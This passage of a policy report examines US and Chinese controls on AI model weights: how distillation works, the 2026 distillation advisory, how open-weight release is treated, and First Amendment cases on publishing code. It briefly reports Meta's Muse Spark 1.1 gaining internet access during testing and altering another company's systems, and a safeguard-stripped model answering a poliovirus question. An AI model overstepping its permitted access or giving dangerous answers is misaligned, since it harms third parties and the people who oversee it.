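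Restrictions could also slow legitimate work. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Under the proposal, governments would reassess restrictions regularly, but a new outbreak would require exceptions within days.

### Controlled information in a model's answers

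US export rules already cover some information a model might output. The Export Administration Regulations control unpublished information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, including Nipah virus and ricin. The State Department has stricter rules for technical data about weapons. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that if a public model gives such information to a foreign citizen, the company that developed or deployed it could be responsible for an export.

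Rules on exporting technical information can apply regardless of who made the model or owns its weights. A Texas company that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers could be exporting technology if the model sends a customer in Jordan unpublished instructions for making ricin. If the customer downloads the weights and runs them in Jordan, no US company sends the answer, and US authorities have little to act on. Rules on technical information can cover dangerous answers sent through an API, which weight controls don't cover, but they are of little use once a foreign user has the weights.

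Export controls are also hard to apply to a chatbot. Published information is exempt, so a model that repeats a textbook reveals nothing controlled. But Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel point out that a model trained only on public text can combine facts in ways that no single source does, and the result may count as new controlled information. A provider can't realistically check in seconds whether an answer is new and whether the user is a foreigner, so it is simpler to refuse requests that might produce controlled information, whoever makes them.

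The rules can also hinder safety testing. Many biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, so showing them a model's most dangerous answers may require a license, even inside the United States. A license can take a month or more, while laboratories often have only weeks to test a model. The Commerce Department requires no license to share certain biological technology with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, an arrangement against chemical and biological proliferation, but the State Department has almost no such exemption. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorization for this kind of testing.

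### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Companies don't reveal enough through their APIs for outsiders to do this, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so the word now usually means training on another model's text. The process has four steps:

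1. The developer writes prompts that call for the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs or solving equations.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if that is visible.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token.

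One million answers of 2,000 tokens each make 2 billion tokens, or 0.005 percent of a 40-trillion-token training set. If the teacher's owner charges $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $20,000. Training a student on them takes 6×10^20 operations if it has 50 billion weights and uses all of them for every token, which 32 H100s could perform in about 13 hours. This small amount of text can help because the student has already learned language and many facts in its main training run, and the answers mostly teach it how to use that knowledge.

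Some projects use far less. Reuters describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. The researchers used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters.

The teacher's weights stay on its developer's servers, so a control on weights alone does not stop any of this. Even entry 4E091 would rarely have applied, because it would take 2,000 times the example's 2 billion tokens to reach the entry's one-tenth threshold for training on a closed model's text.

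### The September 2026 advisory and China's reply

On September 8, 2026, the US government accused six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The companies allegedly got around regional bans by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

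The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which might explain why the advisory includes GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, but not why it gives a period before their release.

The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was public for three days in June before the US order shut it down, and it became public again on July 1. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) dates K3's announcement to July 16. Moonshot therefore had about 18 days of public access before the announcement, which is enough time for a late round of fine-tuning but hardly enough to shape the main training run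 of so large a model.

China's Commerce Ministry replied on September 9 that the allegations were groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. In July the ministry had said that many US companies distill Chinese models.

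The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, and the advisory calls it legitimate. But the US complaint is also about fake accounts and violations of terms of service. By contrast, a US company that trains on the answers of a Chinese open-weight model usually has a license to use the model. According to Reuters, Chinese officials had told their US counterparts in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

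### How much distillation explains

US officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about how important distillation is. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which supports sanctions in response to distillation, concedes that the public record does not show how much any particular laboratory relies on it.

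In February 2026, Anthropic accused MiniMax of conducting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Lambert estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges yielded 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully, but thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. Anthropic's figures cover only its own models and only the use it detected.

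In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed to reach a given level several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation cut a smaller developer's computing needs fourfold, a tenfold gap would effectively shrink to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI says that its evidence is patchy, and the savings vary widely between benchmarks.

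The difficulty of the skill also matters. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from US frontier models. It scored 52 to 55 percent on grade-school math problems, compared with 3 percent when trained only on questions and final answers. On competition problems, it scored 12 to 16 percent, compared with 11 percent. The low starting scores suggest that some of the improvement came from learning how to set out an answer. A much larger model would probably gain more on hard problems.

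Critics think the US position exaggerates the role of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that frontier models' answers give a student model a very good start in reasoning but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Moonshot's own results give this view some support, since they put K3 ahead of Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. That makes it hard to describe K3 as merely a cheaper copy. The results don't show that K3 owed little to Fable 5, however, because Moonshot chose the benchmarks and a student can overtake its teacher through further training.

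Distillation probably helps Chinese developers substantially, especially those with fewer chips, but the public evidence doesn't support calling it the core of their work.

### What distillation does not transfer

The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights and learns only from the answers its developer collects, so it may not pick up skills that the prompts never call for. Small students also have less capacity to learn. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5 percent, according to Epoch AI. One with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

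Distillation also can't provide all of a student model's training. The best models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the approaches that worked. Lambert explains that the model has to generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power in this stage. A developer that distills therefore still needs a large cluster to build a frontier model, and more chips to serve it to customers.

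A model trained on another model's outputs may lack the original's safeguards, because the original developer's request filters and account bans apply only to its own service. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) argues that capabilities are therefore easier to transfer than the controls on them, and proposes building models whose abilities are harder to copy without their safeguards. Nobody has tested the idea on a frontier model.

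The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A distilled model's weaker average performance is little reassurance to a government worried about one dangerous skill.

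### Proposed remedies

The advisory recommends that US developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a student model's training without alerting its developer. They could also mislead a legitimate customer whose heavy use looks suspicious, which would be serious if the customer relied on the answers for medicine or engineering.

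Detecting distillation is likely to get harder. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* (2026) finds that some Chinese papers discuss ways to avoid detection, and that many of these papers are by researchers tied to the military, the defense industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Antitrust law also makes US developers cautious about exchanging information. Just Security proposes official guidance, followed by a legal safe harbor, so that developers can share details of fraudulent accounts.

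A developer could go further and stop selling API access, offering its best models only through its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory would give up its API business. A developer could also keep its strongest models for internal use, which would leave distillers to train on the outputs of weaker ones.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would require the government to identify the companies responsible and publish their names. Officials would then decide whether to put them on the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets. Some officials also suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

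Adding a company to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy US chips. It might also bar the company from querying US models, depending on whether API access counts as an export, which is unsettled. Even then, a company that already uses false accounts might keep using them. The threat of losing chips may therefore deter distillation more than a ban on access would, at least for a company that still depends on US hardware.

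## What happens to open-weight release when weights are controlled?

A foreign laboratory does not need to steal or distill a model whose developer has posted the weights online, so anyone drafting a control on weights has to decide how to treat open release. US export law exempts open release under a general rule on published information, and China's draft similarly excludes technology already in the public domain.

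### The exclusion for published information

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) stop applying to unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting a file on a public website is enough. The exclusion also covers material sold by subscription, provided anyone may buy one.

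The exclusion covers weights whether they are technology or software, and it does not depend on what the model can do. Suppose BIS had enforced entry 4E091 against a US developer whose model took 3×10^26 operations to train. The developer would have needed a license to sell a copy to a bank in Mumbai, and BIS would probably have refused it. But the developer could have posted the same file on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, without a license. The bank or a weapons laboratory in North Korea could then have downloaded it the same day.

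This oddity remains even though 4E091 is gone. A developer still needs a license to send unpublished weights to a company on the Entity List, but not to publish them openly, even though that company could then download them. Few businesses would publish a model just to avoid paperwork, because doing so gives away the product, so the exclusion matters most for developers that want to publish anyway.

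How open a release must be to qualify for the exclusion is less settled. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary of the 2025 rule, whether an open-weight model qualifies can depend on its license terms. A model under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and share the work, should qualify, while one whose license forbids users to pass on the weights should not. Other licenses allow sharing but prohibit certain uses, and Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open models with restricted use. Prohibiting a use arguably doesn't restrict dissemination, but prohibiting users from giving the weights to a foreign army does. Read literally, the exclusion may not protect a developer that tries to keep its weights from the most dangerous users, though it protects one that gives them to everyone.

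Weights also stay under the regulations until release. A developer that sends them early to a foreign hosting company for a launch-day offering is exporting unpublished technology. The exclusion covers some sharing before publication, such as submitting a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to researchers who do fundamental research. It is debatable whether weights count as any of these, and a commercial host isn't among the permitted recipients.

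BIS has made exceptions to the exclusion before. It still controls some published encryption software unless the source code meets extra criteria. It also controls files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun, even after someone has posted them online. The gun files are the closer precedent because, like weights, they become dangerous when a user loads them into a commercially available machine. BIS could write a third exception for frontier weights, subject to the constitutional limits discussed in the next section.

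### NTIA's advice in 2024

President Biden ordered a study of open weights in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department, conducted the study and received 332 public comments. It published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024, advising the government not to restrict open weights at that time. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

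The agency assessed marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to that of closed models and other existing technology. It expected that restrictions would make models harder for outside researchers to examine and would push investment and talent to more permissive countries. If other countries with capable developers allowed open release, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. A ban would also cut off much of the evidence needed to judge whether it was justified.

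NTIA proposed monitoring instead. Officials would set thresholds for particular risks in advance and act when a model crossed one. In NTIA's example grid, the response depends on how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. If a hobbyist could do it and the materials are heavily regulated, the grid lists restricting both the weights of that class of model and access to closed versions. If it takes a doctorate, the grid lists no action. NTIA offered the grid as a template for experts to fill in and did not recommend those particular thresholds.

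The plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between when a new ability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open ones. Officials would test closed models to get early warning of new abilities. They would have to act before the first open model caught up, because nobody can withdraw an ability once the weights are out.

### How far open models trail closed ones

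The latest general estimate of this lag is four months. Epoch AI published it on May 29, 2026, based on models released since January and an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. K2.6's score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so the estimated lag for any single model is rough.

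Estimates of how long open-weight models lag behind the frontier are somewhat longer for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its findings on the subject, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the estimate from the UK government's AI institute.

| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
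| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK institute, in Semafor | Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The general estimate of four months also predates Kimi K3, released in July. But these comparisons include only closed models that outsiders can test, and developers may have stronger ones in-house.

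A lag of four to seven months leaves officials little time. NTIA took about five months to go from requesting comments to publishing its report, which only recommended further study.

### What else has changed since 2024

President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025. That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios welcomed them as something for America to export. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official US Should Export Not Ban OpenWeight AI Models* (2025) quotes him as saying policymakers had been debating a ban a year earlier and the administration had changed course.

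The leading open developers have changed too. NTIA's examples in 2024 were Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute and EleutherAI, none of them Chinese. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (August 2026), Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, more than US models.

There is also better evidence that open models can be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from China's Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The fixes were already public, so the model could work backward from each one to the flaw. It produced attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. In NTIA's terms, the marginal risk is smaller than this suggests, since a closed model might do the same,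 but nobody can cut off access for someone who has downloaded the weights.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The US government's support for open models weakened in July 2026, at least for Chinese ones. Six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale and of using restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and Entity List designations. Other officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation. According to MacCarthy, Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned successfully against such restrictions. Nvidia had an interest in opposing them because people need chips to run open models.

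The proposed penalties are better suited to addressing the complaint about Moonshot's conduct than to restricting K3 itself. Export controls govern what leaves a country, and a US company that downloads K3 is importing it. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that an Entity List designation would restrict what Americans may send to Moonshot without stopping anyone in the United States from downloading its model. An earlier bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have banned all exports of models to China and all imports from it, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, written soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. Stout thinks measures against services and transactions, such as limits on government purchasing, would have a better chance in court than a ban on a free file.

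The dispute also produced an economic argument against open weights in general. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, because a developer can't recover its costs if a free substitute follows within months. On this view, the state would eventually have to provide AI as public infrastructure. Stout replies that free software has not stopped private investment and that companies have built large businesses around Linux, a free operating system. But producing each new version of Linux did not require spending hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. Ball's argument is therefore stronger for frontier training than for software generally, but it supports industrial policy more than export controls.

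Ball also said China's open-weight strategy is partly an unintended result of US export controls. A developer short of chips can't serve many customers itself, so it has less to lose by letting others run the model on their own hardware. If that is right, chip controls have encouraged the releases that make weight controls harder to sustain. Moonshot's shortage of capacity after K3 came out fits this account, but Chinese companies may have other reasons for open release, such as winning users from better-known US rivals.

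### Four policies for open release

A government that controls closed weights can exempt open ones, require a license for those above some cut-off, delay their release, or review each model beforehand. The table shows one workable version of each option.

| Policy | Who applies | When | Models fine-tuned from published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nobody | Never | Free if published; otherwise under the rules for closed weights |
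| License above a cut-off | Whoever first posts the weights | Before posting | New license only after substantial further training |
| Delay | Nobody, but the developer notifies officials | When the closed version launches | Free once the original is public |
| Review of each model | The developer of any model in scope | Before any release, open or closed | New review only after substantial further training |

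The difficult case for an exemption is a company that improves a published model and keeps the result closed. The 2025 rule allowed such a company a lot of further training, with a limit that National Law Review ties to the compute used to train the most advanced open model. If that model took 4×10^26 operations, the company could have trained it with 25% more compute, kept the new weights private and sold them abroad. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The distillation run in the previous section's example used about one forty-thousandth of the rule's minimum allowance.

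Licensing open release would turn an export license into approval of a product, because a published model goes to everyone for every purpose and officials could judge only the model itself. They would also have to consider how users could modify it. If BIS approved a model because it refused questions about pathogens, a user might remove the refusals in minutes. Requiring a new license for every modified version would be unworkable, since Just Security counts more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

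A delay is simpler to run. Officials could use the time to test the closed version, and software companies could use the model to find and repair flaws in their products before attackers had a copy. NTIA describes a related practice, staged release, in which vetted researchers get access before the public. It notes that research into a model's social effects can take weeks to years. A fixed delay of three or six months would therefore suit a search for software flaws better than a study of social effects.

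The broadest of the four policies reviews every model in scope. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for Chinese models on the same terms as any others. The early Just Security article favors limiting the riskiest models, such as those that could help design biological weapons, to vetted researchers and leaving the rest open. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would likewise open a model only as far as its developer can show it is safe. They found no common industry standard for that decision, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

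The US government now has a voluntary review for frontier models, but it reportedly exempts open-weight models from US companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). MacCarthy uses Meta to show how strange this exemption is. During security testing, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently exempt that model from the review.

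Critics call it pointless to test safeguards that users can strip out, but reviewers can meet this objection by removing the safeguards themselves and testing what is left. Such a test would also cover most later fine-tuned versions, because it measures what the weights can do after someone has tried to misuse them. MacCarthy instead answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak, because a closed model's developer can still monitor its own service and close accounts.

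### Does the exemption defeat the control?

The argument against exempting open weights is that a government restricts closed weights to keep some ability away from certain people, and the restriction fails as soon as any developer publishes a model with the same ability. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, so controlling closed weights keeps each new ability from those people for roughly that long. After that, the control mainly burdens the companies that still sell closed models. The 2025 rule allowed for this by letting its limit rise as open models improved.

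A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall published weights. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The anecdote shows that a developer's refusal training gives little protection after release, though it doesn't show that the answer would have worked or that it went beyond what is in libraries. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for something else.

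Semafor reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open models potentially present a higher risk and suggested safety tests for all powerful models. Anthropic competes with open models, which is a reason for some caution about his view, though it doesn't affect whether the technical point is correct.

The case for restricting open-weight release, like the case for weight controls generally, is strongest when the goal is to keep models from small groups. It is much weaker when the target is China, since Chinese companies publish the leading open models themselves.

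### Does restriction hand the field to China?

Supporters of the exemption expect foreign users to switch to Chinese models if US ones disappear. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train a frontier model, and many don't want to depend on a closed foreign service, so they will build on whatever open weights are available. Just Security argues that restricting US releases would not slow Chinese progress and would steer these users toward Chinese models, whose developers would gain revenue and influence over technical standards. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications, with developers giving away the weights so that Chinese companies can sell the products around them.

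The download figures support part of this argument. Chinese models are popular and widely adapted. But Just Security concedes that downloads alone do not produce products or revenue. The Chinese lead also grew while US open weights were exempt, so the exemption alone has not kept US developers ahead. Restrictions would probably make their position worse, but how much worse depends on the capability cut-off. A rule that covered only one or two exceptionally capable models a year would leave a university in Nairobi plenty of American models to choose from.

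A restriction can also hurt defenders. Stout notes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, released the cybersecurity systems from its AI competition as open source, and argues that open models may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices. The same models can help attackers, who may need fewer copies to do damage than defenders need to prevent it. Still, a hospital that can't send its network logs to an outside company has a use for a model it can run itself.

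### Acting before or around release

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a position between a general ban and a general exemption. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. An advantage of this position is that officials don't have to track down copies of the weights around the world.

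Under current law, BIS can already restrict transfers of unpublished weights to foreign partners, if necessary with an is-informed letter. Whether it could use such a letter to forbid publication is a separate legal question. A narrower measure would require developers to store unreleased weights securely until a review is finished, which would also protect models that nobody intends to publish.

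Around release, the most useful places to enforce controls are the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them. MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban against services such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Enforcement is weaker against distribution websites than against cloud companies because developers can release weights without those websites. The French developer Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single website could take it down.

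Running a large model is easier to police than copying its weights because most users have to rent the hardware. A single copy of Kimi K3 fills the memory of about 35 H100 chips. A small company in Ohio would normally run it through a cloud provider, which the US could ban from hosting it. The ban would do less to stop a foreign intelligence service with its own servers, and it would become less effective over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. Controlling a model's hosts therefore delays its use for longer than controlling its weights, but it works by controlling access to chips.

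### What one country can achieve alone

Suppose a US developer wants to publish a model with some new ability now, and a foreign developer will publish an equal one in F months. A US rule that delays the release by D months delays public access to the ability by D or F months, whichever is shorter. Even a permanent ban delays access by only F months, and if the foreign model is already public, there is no delay.

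A US ban on releasing OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 would have withheld little general ability that the world did not already have. The model, the larger of OpenAI's open models that month, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, while a Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier scored 145.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and gpt-oss-120b may have been better at some dangerous task that the index does not measure.

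The June order on Anthropic's closed models met a similar difficulty. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under the MIT license and advertised it as a model without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the order's reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. This is somewhat overstated, because Anthropic also added a safeguard before the government lifted the order, and open models were probably still months behind Fable 5 on cybersecurity. The availability of foreign models made the order harder to maintain, but it wasn't clearly the reason for lifting it.

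A US licensing rule could cover some foreign releases if, like the 2025 rule, it extended to models trained on US-controlled chips. It would then depend entirely on the chip entries, and BIS would struggle to enforce it against a company in Beijing that has already posted the weights.

The other way to lengthen F is an agreement. MacCarthy proposes that the United States and China cooperate on a narrow set of shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model had to pass a safety review before entering its market. China's policy does not rule this out. Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in a speech on July 17, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that he also called for security and controllability, and concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance these with openness.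 The October draft would give officials advance notice of the most advanced releases. If officials began refusing some of those releases, US restrictions on comparable models would gain more time than they do now.

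## Can the US lawfully require a license to publish weights?

A license to publish weights is much harder to defend in court than a license to ship a chip, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. A developer that posts weights offers information to anyone who wants it, usually along with code and a technical paper, while a company that exports a chip is shipping a machine. A rule that requires permission before speaking is called a prior restraint, and courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional. The government can more easily justify punishing someone after publication.

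A license to send an unpublished file to one foreign customer is closer to the chip case. US rules mostly avoid requiring licenses for publication because they exclude published information. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, that exclusion reflects First Amendment values. To control publication, BIS would have to write an exception to the exclusion for weights. The government did this for encryption software in the 1990s, and programmers and professors sued.

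### The encryption cases

US officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use strong encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence, so export rules treated posting encryption software online as an export. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, the State Department told him to get a license before publishing the code and, at first, even the paper that described it. Bernstein sued, and added the Commerce Department to the suit after it took over the rules in 1996.

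In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one against the government. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and the majority found that cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could make a computer do. The majority answered that expression keeps its protection even if it also has a function. It also did not matter that the rules covered only exports, because the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak, whoever the listeners were.

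The majority objected mainly to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a license whenever publication might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the judges thought was hardly a limit. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide, but it could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court.

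The dissenting judge thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people want the code in order to encrypt things. The majority took no position on machine-readable object code, which weights resemble more than they resemble source code, so it left the status of weights largely open. The opinion is also not binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel, which never ruled (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

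Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department allowed Junger to export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a license for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that the code's function matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. Because the rules had just changed, the Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the license requirement was lawful.

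The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), helps the government most. Film studios had sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. A federal copyright statute bans the distribution of such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order to take DeCSS down. The judges reasoned that code, unlike a recipe, can take effect at the click of a mouse, without a person reading and following it, and can spread around the world at once. They compared the ban to one on skeleton keys, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

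Weights also perform a function when someone runs them, so a government lawyer would rely heavily on *Corley*. But in that case a judge banned DeCSS after a trial, under a statute that described the forbidden tools. An official who refused a license to publish weights would act before any court had heard the case.

The dispute over files for 3D-printed guns is closer in this respect. In 2013 the State Department told the group Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a pistol, which people had already downloaded more than 100,000 times. The group sued in 2015. In 2016 a federal appeals court left the restriction in place while the case continued, but it did not decide whether the files were speech.

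### What happened to the encryption rules

The government loosened its rules before any court forced it to. In January 2000, three months before the *Junger* decision, the Commerce Department began letting people post encryption source code without a license if they sent it a copy or the web address. The Sixth Circuit noted that most other encryption software in electronic form still needed a license. Later changes extended this permission to object code compiled from published source code. Since 2021, BIS has required notice only for published source code that uses non-standard cryptography.

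This left the constitutional question open. Camp's *Code as Speech* describes how appeals courts sent *Junger* and a third encryption suit, *Karn*, back to lower courts, while *Bernstein* was awaiting its rehearing. But the change in the rules suggests a milder option for weights. If developers only had to tell BIS what they were publishing and where, no official could block a release, and a court would have much less to object to.

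### Are weights speech?

The argument that weights are not speech starts with how people use them. Rozenshtein points out that even a skilled engineer can't understand a model's weights by looking at them. People share them to run the model. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 about a California bill, adds that nobody writes weights, since training produces them. On this view, weights fail the Supreme Court's usual test for expressive conduct, which requires someone to intend a particular message that an audience would probably understand.

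Researchers do learn from published weights, by probing them with software or altering them to see what changes. Rozenshtein responds with the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to teach them how it works. The example is good, but Kerr used it to criticize *Junger*, so a court that follows *Junger* may not find it persuasive. Weights still differ from source code, which programmers write partly for each other.

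Civil-liberties groups take the other side. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment may limit how it regulates open models. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that free expression requires access to tools such as language models. Another essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity.

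Weights could count as protected speech even though nobody can read them. The judges in *Corley* said that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But a person would have written that novel, whereas weights are produced by training. A developer could reply that it also makes editorial choices when it selects the training data and shapes how the model answers. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as expression, although Justice Barrett wondered whether that would hold if an AI made the choices. The developer's claim seems strongest for a model trained to argue a definite viewpoint, and much weaker for a model's ability to find software flaws, which nobody meant as a message.

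Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. Publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation would be expression, though the government could still win if its reasons were good enough. A ban might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Rozenshtein thinks this matters little because most users reach models through the cloud and don't need the weights. Most don't, but a journalist who can't risk sending a source's documents to a company's servers does.

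The case against treating bare weights as speech seems stronger than the case for it, but a licensing rule may still be unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet it classifies restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. A release usually includes code and a paper too, so a careful rule would cover only the weights file.

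### What the government would have to prove

The answer about speech determines how closely a court examines the rule.

| How the court sees the rule | Standard of review | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
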